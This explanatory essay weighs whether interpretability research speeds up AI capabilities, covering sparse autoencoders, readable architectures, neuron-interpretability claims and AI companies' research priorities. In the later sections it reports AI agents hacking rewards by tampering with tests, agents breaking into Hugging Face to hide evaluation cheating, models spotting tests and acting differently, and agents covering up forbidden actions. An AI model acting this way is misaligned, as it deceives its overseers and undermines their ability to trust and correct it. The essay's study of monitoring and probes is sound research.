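The clear gains come from choosing data and scoring answers. That makes sense, because the SAE's mistakes do less harm there than in steering, where every mistake directly affects the model's output. A model trained on problems that an SAE chose runs without the SAE afterwards, so imperfect reconstruction doesn't degrade its output, and a few badly chosen problems among thousands hardly matter.

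The two closest results come from the two largest models in the data-selection studies. This is only weak evidence that the benefit shrinks with size, because the 4B model gained as much as the 1.7B one, and Llama differs from Qwen in much more than size. A developer of a very large model couldn't predict the gain from these figures. It is also unclear whether the gain extends beyond mathematics. When Li and colleagues tested their models on coding and reading, IRDS was slightly ahead of its competitors on two models but a point behind random selection on Qwen3-4B.

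### Gains from other kinds of interpretability

SAEs are one of many tools that researchers have used to improve models. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews more than 200 papers that locate the part of a model responsible for something and then change it. The review defines interpretability broadly, and includes methods that need only simple measurements, such as skipping layers that barely change their input and storing sensitive layers at higher precision.

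The most informative cases compare a targeted change with standard training for the same purpose:

- Sinii and colleagues (2025) trained only steering vectors, leaving all of the model's weights alone, and matched the reasoning scores of models that had gone through full reinforcement learning.
- Chen and colleagues (2024) found that about 4% of attention heads contributed most to sycophancy. Fine-tuning only those heads reduced it and preserved general reasoning better than ordinary fine-tuning did.
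- Tang and colleagues (2025) got models to produce long chains of reasoning by editing their activations, without extensive fine-tuning.

The steering-vector result has the strongest baseline, and it supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. If a few added vectors can produce the same gains, the training can't have needed to store much new knowledge. It is less clear that the gains came from interpretability. The idea of a steering vector came from work on model internals, but reinforcement learning found the vectors, and nobody had to understand them first.

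The sycophancy study relied more on understanding the model, because the researchers had to find the right attention heads before they could train them. Training them reduced the alignment tax (the ability a model loses through alignment training) but added no new ability.

Zhang and colleagues warn that targeted changes can have unexpected effects elsewhere in a model. In one study, changing a very small number of neurons badly damaged a model's general command of language. They recommend that researchers who report better maths scores from such a change also test the model's other abilities. They also expect tracing a behaviour to individual components to become impractical in models with more than 100 billion parameters, which would force researchers to use coarser methods in the models where a gain would matter most.

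## Models built to be easier to interpret

Probes and sparse autoencoders are tools for interpreting networks that engineers built for performance alone. Some researchers have instead changed the network so that a person can interpret its parts directly. If understanding and performance rise together, these designs should at least tend to perform about as well as ordinary models.

Mathematics does not guarantee a link between how readable a network is and how well it performs. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, one for "cat" and one for "car". Someone could rotate those outputs by 45° and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights. A picture of a cat that used to give (1, 0) would now give (0.71, 0.71), and neither number would mean much by itself, but the network's answers would be exactly the same. Any link must therefore come from how networks train or from what people do with their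 understanding of them.

### Softmax linear units

In 2022, Anthropic tried to make single neurons readable by changing the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. Ordinary activation functions treat each neuron separately. In a softmax linear unit (SoLU), a neuron's output also depends on the rest of the layer:

output of neuron *i* = *x*ᵢ × *e*^*x*ᵢ / Σ *e*^*x*ⱼ

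Training with SoLU favours giving each concept its own neuron, because SoLU shrinks an input spread across several neurons more than one concentrated on a single neuron. In a layer of eight neurons, for example, a vector with 4 on one neuron and 0 on the rest has the same length as a vector with 2 on each of four neurons and 0 on the rest. SoLU turns the 4 into 3.5 and each 2 into 0.44, so the concentrated vector loses 11% of its length and the spread-out one loses 78%.

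On its own, SoLU made models worse at predicting text. The researchers fixed this by adding a normalisation step that rescales the layer's output to a standard size. In blinded tests, people could then quickly form a clear hypothesis about 60% of neurons, up from 35%, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. But the rescaling also undoes some of the shrinking, so spread-out concepts can still reach the next layer. The researchers suspected that SoLU made some concepts easier to read and others harder.

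The more readable models performed about as well as standard ones, but no better. Developers of open models have mostly kept other activation functions, as we would expect if readability alone gives capability researchers no reason to switch.

### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained to have few connections between neurons. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, a neuron typically has thousands of connections, which makes tracing a computation through them impractical. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until the sparsest models had only about one nonzero weight in a thousand.

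The models learned to predict computer code. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance on that task, and called what was left the circuit. In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the place where the text ends.

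Circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit made the model do very badly on the task, which shows that it had been relying on those few parts.

The sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models with a similar loss, partly because AI chips multiply whole matrices and save little time when most of the entries are zero. In a network of fixed size, zeroing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network larger eases this trade-off, so a bigger sparse model can be both more capable and easier to interpret than a smaller one. But the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and leading models have many thousands of times as many.

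A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tests whether a person can explain single weights, a stricter test than explaining a circuit. It covers a sparse model trained on code, a matched sparse and dense pair trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The paper also notes that zero weights are trivial to explain. Counting them inflates the share of explained weights in a model that is nearly all zeros, so the share of nonzero weights with an explanation is the more useful measure.

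With a fixed budget, then, making a model readable in this way greatly reduces its performance. The shared-knowledge argument could still hold, because an engineer might learn something from a sparse model and use it in a dense one. OpenAI's researchers built a possible way to do this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's. They did this to explain the dense model, though, and a better explanation of how a model closes quotation marks is far from enough to improve the model.

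### Mixtures of readable experts

Mixture-of-experts models use a kind of sparsity that takes less computation. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Developers adopted the design because it lets a model store more knowledge without more computation per token. It may also help interpretability, since an expert that handles only one kind of token should be easier to describe.

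Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) noted in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* that wide layers with few active neurons tend to be the easiest to interpret. Training such a layer directly takes too much compute, so they built one out of experts in a model called MoE-X. Few neurons are active within each expert, and the router prioritises the experts whose activity would be sparsest. They report that MoE-X is much easier to interpret than dense models and performs comparably on chess and ordinary text. In language modelling, it had a lower perplexity than GPT-2.

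Monet, a design that researchers in South Korea published in late 2024, splits each layer much further, into 262,144 experts. Storing that many separately would take far too much memory, so Monet builds each expert by combining one of 512 first halves with one of 512 second halves. Its test scores were competitive with those of dense models with the same total number of parameters. The researchers could also remove much of the model's knowledge of one subject by switching off the experts for it, with little effect on other subjects.

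Neither result shows that readability improves performance. An ordinary mixture of experts usually beats a dense model that uses the same compute per token. If a readable mixture only matches the dense model, the changes made for readability may have removed part of that advantage. An ordinary mixture with the same number of total and active parameters is therefore a harder and fairer baseline. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is an easy baseline. Still, these designs clearly sacrifice far less efficiency than zeroing 99.9% of the weights does.

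*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) raises the possibility that the sparsity that makes large models efficient also makes them easier to interpret. It examines mixture-of-experts models that nobody designed for this purpose. Probes showed that their experts were less polysemantic (less likely to respond to several unrelated things) than the corresponding layers of dense models. Automatic labelling of hundreds of experts indicated that they specialise in narrow linguistic operations more than in broad subjects such as medicine.

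Some of this apparent order may come from the router, since any neuron will look like a specialist if it only receives one kind of token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that neurons inside experts looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. In two models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. An engineer may not care where the order comes from, but these results mean that the individual neurons aren't necessarily any cleaner than those of a dense model.

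### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that changes engineers made to help deep networks learn had unintentionally made their neurons readable too. He had earlier helped establish the opposite view by publishing, with Chris Olah and others, the best-known examples of neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things.

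Those examples came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied closely. One of its neurons responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a sharp V shape they share. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, fox faces and rising flames also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes suppress it. In another famous case, a car detector seemed to spread its signal across a group of dog neurons. Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination, although researchers had thought the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to recover.

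He still had to explain the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neuron made sense. He blames the architecture. An earlier article on the same network, *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, gave a similar explanation for some messy neurons in the early layers, suggesting that the training signal may have barely reached them. InceptionV1 came before batch normalisation and the Adam training algorithm, two techniques that make deep networks much easier to train.

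Cammarata tested this by training an InceptionV1 with standard improvements developed since the original, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The small versions had general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, which split into neurons for particular kinds in the larger versions.

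This is the most direct evidence that readability and performance can improve together, but it gives little support to the idea that understanding a model improves its performance. Better training caused both improvements, and the engineers responsible were not trying to understand the model. If the pattern holds, capability research makes models easier to interpret as a side effect, which is the reverse of the concern that safety research speeds up capabilities. The test also changed several parts of the design at once, so it can't show which change made the neurons readable.

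Another experiment was meant to test superposition, the hypothesis that networks overlap unrelated features when they run out of neurons. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. *推翻一切！* (雷峰网, 2026), another Chinese account, reports that all ten neurons remained interpretable and that each covered a broader range of patterns. One of them, for curves and loops, replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

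This test may be weaker than it looks. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, networks overlapped only features that were usually absent. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, so even someone who accepts superposition might expect ten broad curve detectors here.

Some older evidence also points the other way. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on InceptionV1's early layers and found curve detectors that weren't apparent from single neurons, including some that filled gaps in the known set. The SAEs also split some neurons that responded to a mix of features into parts with clearer meanings. Reading neurons one at a time therefore seems to miss some features, even in layers that researchers had always considered easy to interpret.

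### Ninety percent of neurons

Cammarata's figures for language models drew the most attention. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

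Earlier figures were far lower. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could explain about 1.7% of neurons in a much older model, even by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models, tools and standards, so comparing their figures doesn't show how much more readable language models have become.

The percentage depends heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron in the essay responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other sea voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Looking only at the strongest activations will show one clear job, but including the weaker ones may show several. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with how weak an activation is counted. He regards the number as a rough guide and says he included it because early readers felt lost without one.

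His explanation for odd combinations is "recursive generalisation", in which, during training, a neuron starts responding to new things related to those it already detects. One neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Researchers can check such a history by tracking the neuron during training. Without that check, the idea could explain almost any combination, because a clever person can find a chain of associations between almost any two concepts.

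The best way to check that an explanation wasn't made up after the fact is to test its predictions. For 200 randomly chosen neurons, AI agents used the written explanations to compose new texts that should activate the neuron and similar texts that shouldn't. DeepTech深科技 reports that 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others. Explanations made up after the fact would do much worse. However, the 76% covers only explanations the team could properly evaluate, and an explanation can pass this test while missing another of the neuron's functions.

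The technical paper that followed in November is more cautious. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in the model they studied have a single role, or one that matters far more than the others, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, which are also the easiest to describe.

### Which texts, and how many neurons?

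Results like these depend on the texts that researchers use to inspect the neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is meant to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron might look easy to interpret on ordinary web pages but do something quite different on a jailbreak, random strings of words, or a puzzle whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. testingthewaters asks Goodfire to describe its texts and try these harder kinds, and also proposes a standard: an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt.

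Readable neurons also don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. She expects it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer adds to, because the need to compress information is much greater there. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons while SAEs remain useful for the residual stream, where researchers often apply them.

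Other specialists were unimpressed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that Christopher Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but said it didn't change the big picture much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

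Replying to a question online, he also said that better-performing models are easier to interpret, according to 雷峰网. inneratom-ai's measurements on 23 open models allow a partial check. The study kept the most strongly activated neurons for each token, set the others to zero, and recorded how many had to be kept for prediction loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the rise Tigges and colleagues had accepted in their single model. The table covers the four families of dense models.

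| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose about 20-fold. Whether larger models are easier to interpret therefore depends on the task. It may well be easier to find out what one neuron does in a large model. But an engineer tracing a wrong answer has hundreds of thousands of active neurons to consider for every token, and would need to know how they combine as well as what each one means.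 Improving a model by understanding it usually requires this broader knowledge, which is still hardest to get in the largest models.

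## What AI companies spend and do

If improving a model depends on understanding it, the companies that build the largest models have the most to gain from interpretability and should be willing to fund it. How much they spend on it is therefore some evidence of what they expect from the research.

A company's spending on safety research is weak evidence that the research speeds up capabilities. A developer that hires ten interpretability researchers may want models that are better at mathematics, but it may also want to find out why an agent deleted a customer's files, to reassure regulators or to attract staff. The timing of a deal and the tasks a company gives its researchers are slightly stronger evidence.

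### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, the interpretability company, for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (November 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, already backed Goodfire.

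The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted help explaining failures. But *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, published in The Information, reports that Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work. Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable would interest someone looking for a better architecture as much as someone investigating a breach.

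The price isn't decisive evidence either. If a company spends $50 billion a year on compute, a tool that cuts the compute it needs by 1% would be worth $500 million a year. A $5 billion purchase could then pay for itself in ten years through a gain that nobody outside the company would notice. The company could also justify the price by the value of the staff, or by expecting to avoid one very expensive security failure. And OpenAI never paid that price. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the report that Goodfire said no because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise.

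OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced a smaller agreement with Goodfire, one of four organisations that will examine OpenAI's models from inside. Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to analyse the models' internals. OpenAI gives the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who are supposed to use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

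Apollo Research, another of the four, has a job that looks much more like an audit. Its team of six will spend four months testing claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability, but he thinks the Goodfire arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. A contractor's usual job is to help the client make a better product, and debugging a training run can do that even if everyone involved is thinking about safety.

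### Catching models that cheat

Reward hacking shows how closely the two purposes can overlap. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by changing the tests that check its code. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for a way to get away with cheating on an evaluation, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Goodfire's researchers found a clear signal of reward hacking in models' activations and built probes that detect the hacking as it happens.

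Suppose a model attempts 1,000 programming tasks during training and passes the tests on 600, but 60 of those passes come from tampering. Ordinary training rewards all 600, which reinforces both programming and tampering. If a probe catches the 60, training rewards only the 540 genuine solutions, and the resulting model is safer and quite possibly better at programming.

The model's measured score could still go down. If it stops tampering and nothing else changes, it passes 54% of the tasks instead of 60%. A researcher who looked only at the benchmark would record an alignment tax, although the model still solves as many tasks honestly as before. Any test that a model can cheat on has this problem, so before-and-after comparisons may understate how much this kind of safety work improves a product.

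As with other uses of interpretability, the gain can be credited to interpretability only if the probe works better than a simpler method, such as fixing the tests or having a second model read the agent's actions. Training against a probe could also teach the model to cheat without triggering it, a risk with any internal signal used as a reward.

Goodfire has a commercial reason to show that its methods work, because it sells a platform called Silico, with versions for language models, the life sciences, and robotics and computer vision. Its plan for *intentional design*, which means steering what a network learns during training, would appeal to model developers whether or not they cared about safety. A clear rise in general ability over a well-tuned baseline would be its strongest selling point. Its work on hallucinations and on Ai2's Olmo models was mainly about reliability and refusals,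 which customers also value.

Some of its sales should have little effect on the pace of AI. For example, a biologist who uses interpretability to find out what a model has learned about proteins learns more biology without changing the model.

### DeepMind gives up on complete understanding

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for a near-complete account of how a network works. It would instead choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and use whatever method solved them. Each project would need a "proxy task", a test on today's models that measures the researchers' progress.

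*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. The team was disappointed by the results of more ambitious work, including its own. Existing techniques work poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length. Newer models also behave in ways worth studying, such as noticing when someone is testing them, which researchers could only speculate about before. The team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that very powerful AI arrives much sooner.

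When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about being in real use. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda told an audience that the field's more ambitious work had been basically useless for this purpose.

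DeepMind had drawn a similar lesson from its SAE research. For the first half of 2024, the team measured how accurately its SAEs rebuilt activations and how few features they needed. It later decided that it had learned little from these measurements, because nobody could say how accurate an SAE had to be to be useful. The team learned more once it tried SAEs on real tasks, including the probing tests where simpler methods did better.

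The team does not list capability gains among its reasons. It denies changing direction to prove its worth to Google, and says it has a lot of freedom to pursue what it thinks matters in the long run. If this is true, the decision is better evidence of what these researchers think will help safety than of what Google expects to earn from interpretability.

One of the projects it describes is relevant to capabilities, though. Researchers compared a reasoning model's predictions with those of its base model, token by token, and found them mostly similar. The large differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model reconsidered fairly well.

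The researchers concluded that the base model had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the answers, used the reasoning model to determine when the base model should backtrack, and made it backtrack with a steering vector. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

A team working on safety found a way to make a base model reason better, and used the improvement to check its explanation. The hybrid needs a finished reasoning model to determine when it should reconsider, so it offers a developer nothing beyond what that model already provides. But the explanation could help someone train reasoning models with less compute, since it suggests that much of what they learn is when to take steps such as reconsidering.

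### Curiosity and practical research

The announcement started an argument about which kind of safety research is more likely to advance capabilities. One critic complained that asking for a practical payoff steers people away from important science, because nobody can predict what a breakthrough will be good for. Newton, for example, couldn't have predicted the uses of mechanics before working it out.

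Another commenter agreed about the science but thought this was a reason for caution. He suggested that curiosity had been the main driver of AI progress until commercial motives took over in the last few years. If so, curious safety researchers may make the same kind of discoveries, with the same consequences. The critic replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that deep learning took off when the field put this aside and worked on improving scores.

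The reply fits the history of language models fairly well, since engineers have built very capable ones while understanding little about them. If scores drive progress more than insight does, a team that gives up deep understanding for measurable tasks isn't clearly reducing its side effects on capabilities. Those effects depend on the task. Finding a model's hidden goal does little to improve its mathematics, while better control over what a model learns from fine-tuning could help developers teach it almost anything.

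### Anthropic turns to present-day safety

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the previous year the team had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards basic research on how models think and generalise.

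Models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads only text will therefore miss more, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly.

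Another reason is that AI systems have caused real incidents. Lindsey mentions attacks on people's computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and its written reasoning may not show this.

Both teams have thus moved away from the kind of understanding that should help capabilities most if the shared-knowledge argument is right. If executives at either company had expected a full account of a model's workings to bring large performance gains soon, they would have had good reason to keep the work going. They let it shrink, which is evidence that they didn't expect such gains. The evidence is mild, because safety researchers may have made the choice themselves and other teams at the same companies could be secretly looking for performance gains.

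The new work still has side effects. Explaining why an agent covered up a mistake, for example, helps engineers build an agent that customers can trust with longer jobs. The shift probably makes interpretability less likely to inspire a new architecture and more likely to make products more reliable.

### What developers report about released models

Developers have described several cases where studying a model's behaviour or internals affected how they tested or designed a commercial or openly released model. For comparison, the table includes two cases from the research on attention.

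| Model | What researchers did | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Subtracted a direction linked to being tested | More misaligned behaviour than the ordinary tests had found |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Translated activations into words | Cases where the model treated a situation as a test without writing so |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Read transcripts from its reinforcement learning | Some awareness of being tested, and what looked like frustration |
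| gpt-oss | Gave attention heads a place to put unwanted attention | No comparison with a version that lacked it |
| Qwen3-Next | Added a gate to each attention head | Better predictions and test scores in smaller trial models |

The two Claude cases and the Gemini case are safety checks. They helped researchers find out what a model was doing, and there is no sign in these accounts that they made the model more capable. The Gemini work involved reading transcripts, which DeepMind's team now counts as part of its job, and didn't use the model's internals.

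The gpt-oss and Qwen designs could plausibly have improved general performance, but neither came from safety research. In none of the five cases did safety-motivated interpretability research improve the general performance of a released model.

A company could have used interpretability research to improve its models' capabilities without disclosing it. Companies have good reason to keep valuable improvements secret, whereas publishing an account of a safety audit has little downside and improves their reputation. Public reports therefore probably overstate the share of interpretability work that is purely about safety.

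### Safety's share of research compute

The amount of compute a company gives to safety research roughly limits some of that research's side effects. Anthropic roughly estimated that 6% of its research compute went to safety, though the true share could easily be several points higher or lower.

Gan assumes that safety compute does a fifth as much for capabilities as compute spent on them directly, and that progress rises with the square root of the total. For every 100 units of research compute, 94 go to capabilities, and the 6 for safety add the equivalent of 1.2 more. Capability research would then run about 0.6% faster than if safety research had no side effects. If the company closed its safety teams and gave their chips to capability research, progress would be about 3% faster than that same baseline. On these assumptions, safety research slows the company's capability research by a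 little over 2% on balance.

This estimate leaves out most of what people worry about, because an idea can matter far more than the compute used to develop it. The work that led to H3, for example, needed only small models. The estimate also assumes that each chip-hour goes to either safety or capabilities, but work that makes agents more reliable often serves both.

### When AI does the research

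AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. The independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so outsiders can't check the estimate closely.

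A doubling is far larger than the 0.6% that the side effects of safety research add in the estimate above. Safety research therefore looks unimportant as a cause of recent progress, unless it helped make AI research assistants useful. It probably did to some extent, since an agent that ignores instructions or fakes its results is a poor research assistant. Nobody has measured how much it helped, but if AI assistance accounts for the whole doubling and safety work is responsible for 2% of the value of that assistance, then safety work accounts for 1% of the current pace by this route alone, somewhat more than in the earlier estimate.

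Research agents also make it harder to say which work is safety research. The same agent can look for faster training methods and for a model's hidden goals. Interpretability researchers already rely on agents to describe neurons and to investigate deliberately misaligned models. If a safety team improves such an agent, for example by teaching it to design cleaner experiments, everyone in the company who uses it benefits.

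Monitoring has a similar effect. If agents propose 1,000 changes to a company's code each day and engineers spend ten minutes checking each one, the checking takes about 167 hours. A reliable monitor that flags only 5% of the changes for a person to read would cut this to about 8 hours, leaving the engineers time for other work. The monitor saves time because the company was already checking every change. A company that let its agents work unchecked would spend 8 more hours a day on checking if it adopted the monitor.

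*Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that automation may still help capabilities more than safety, because safety is harder to measure. DeepMind's proxy tasks could narrow the gap by giving agents a safety score to improve. But an agent that works hard to raise a score will also find the flaws in it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only outright admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark made of such admissions but miss a model that deceives more carefully.
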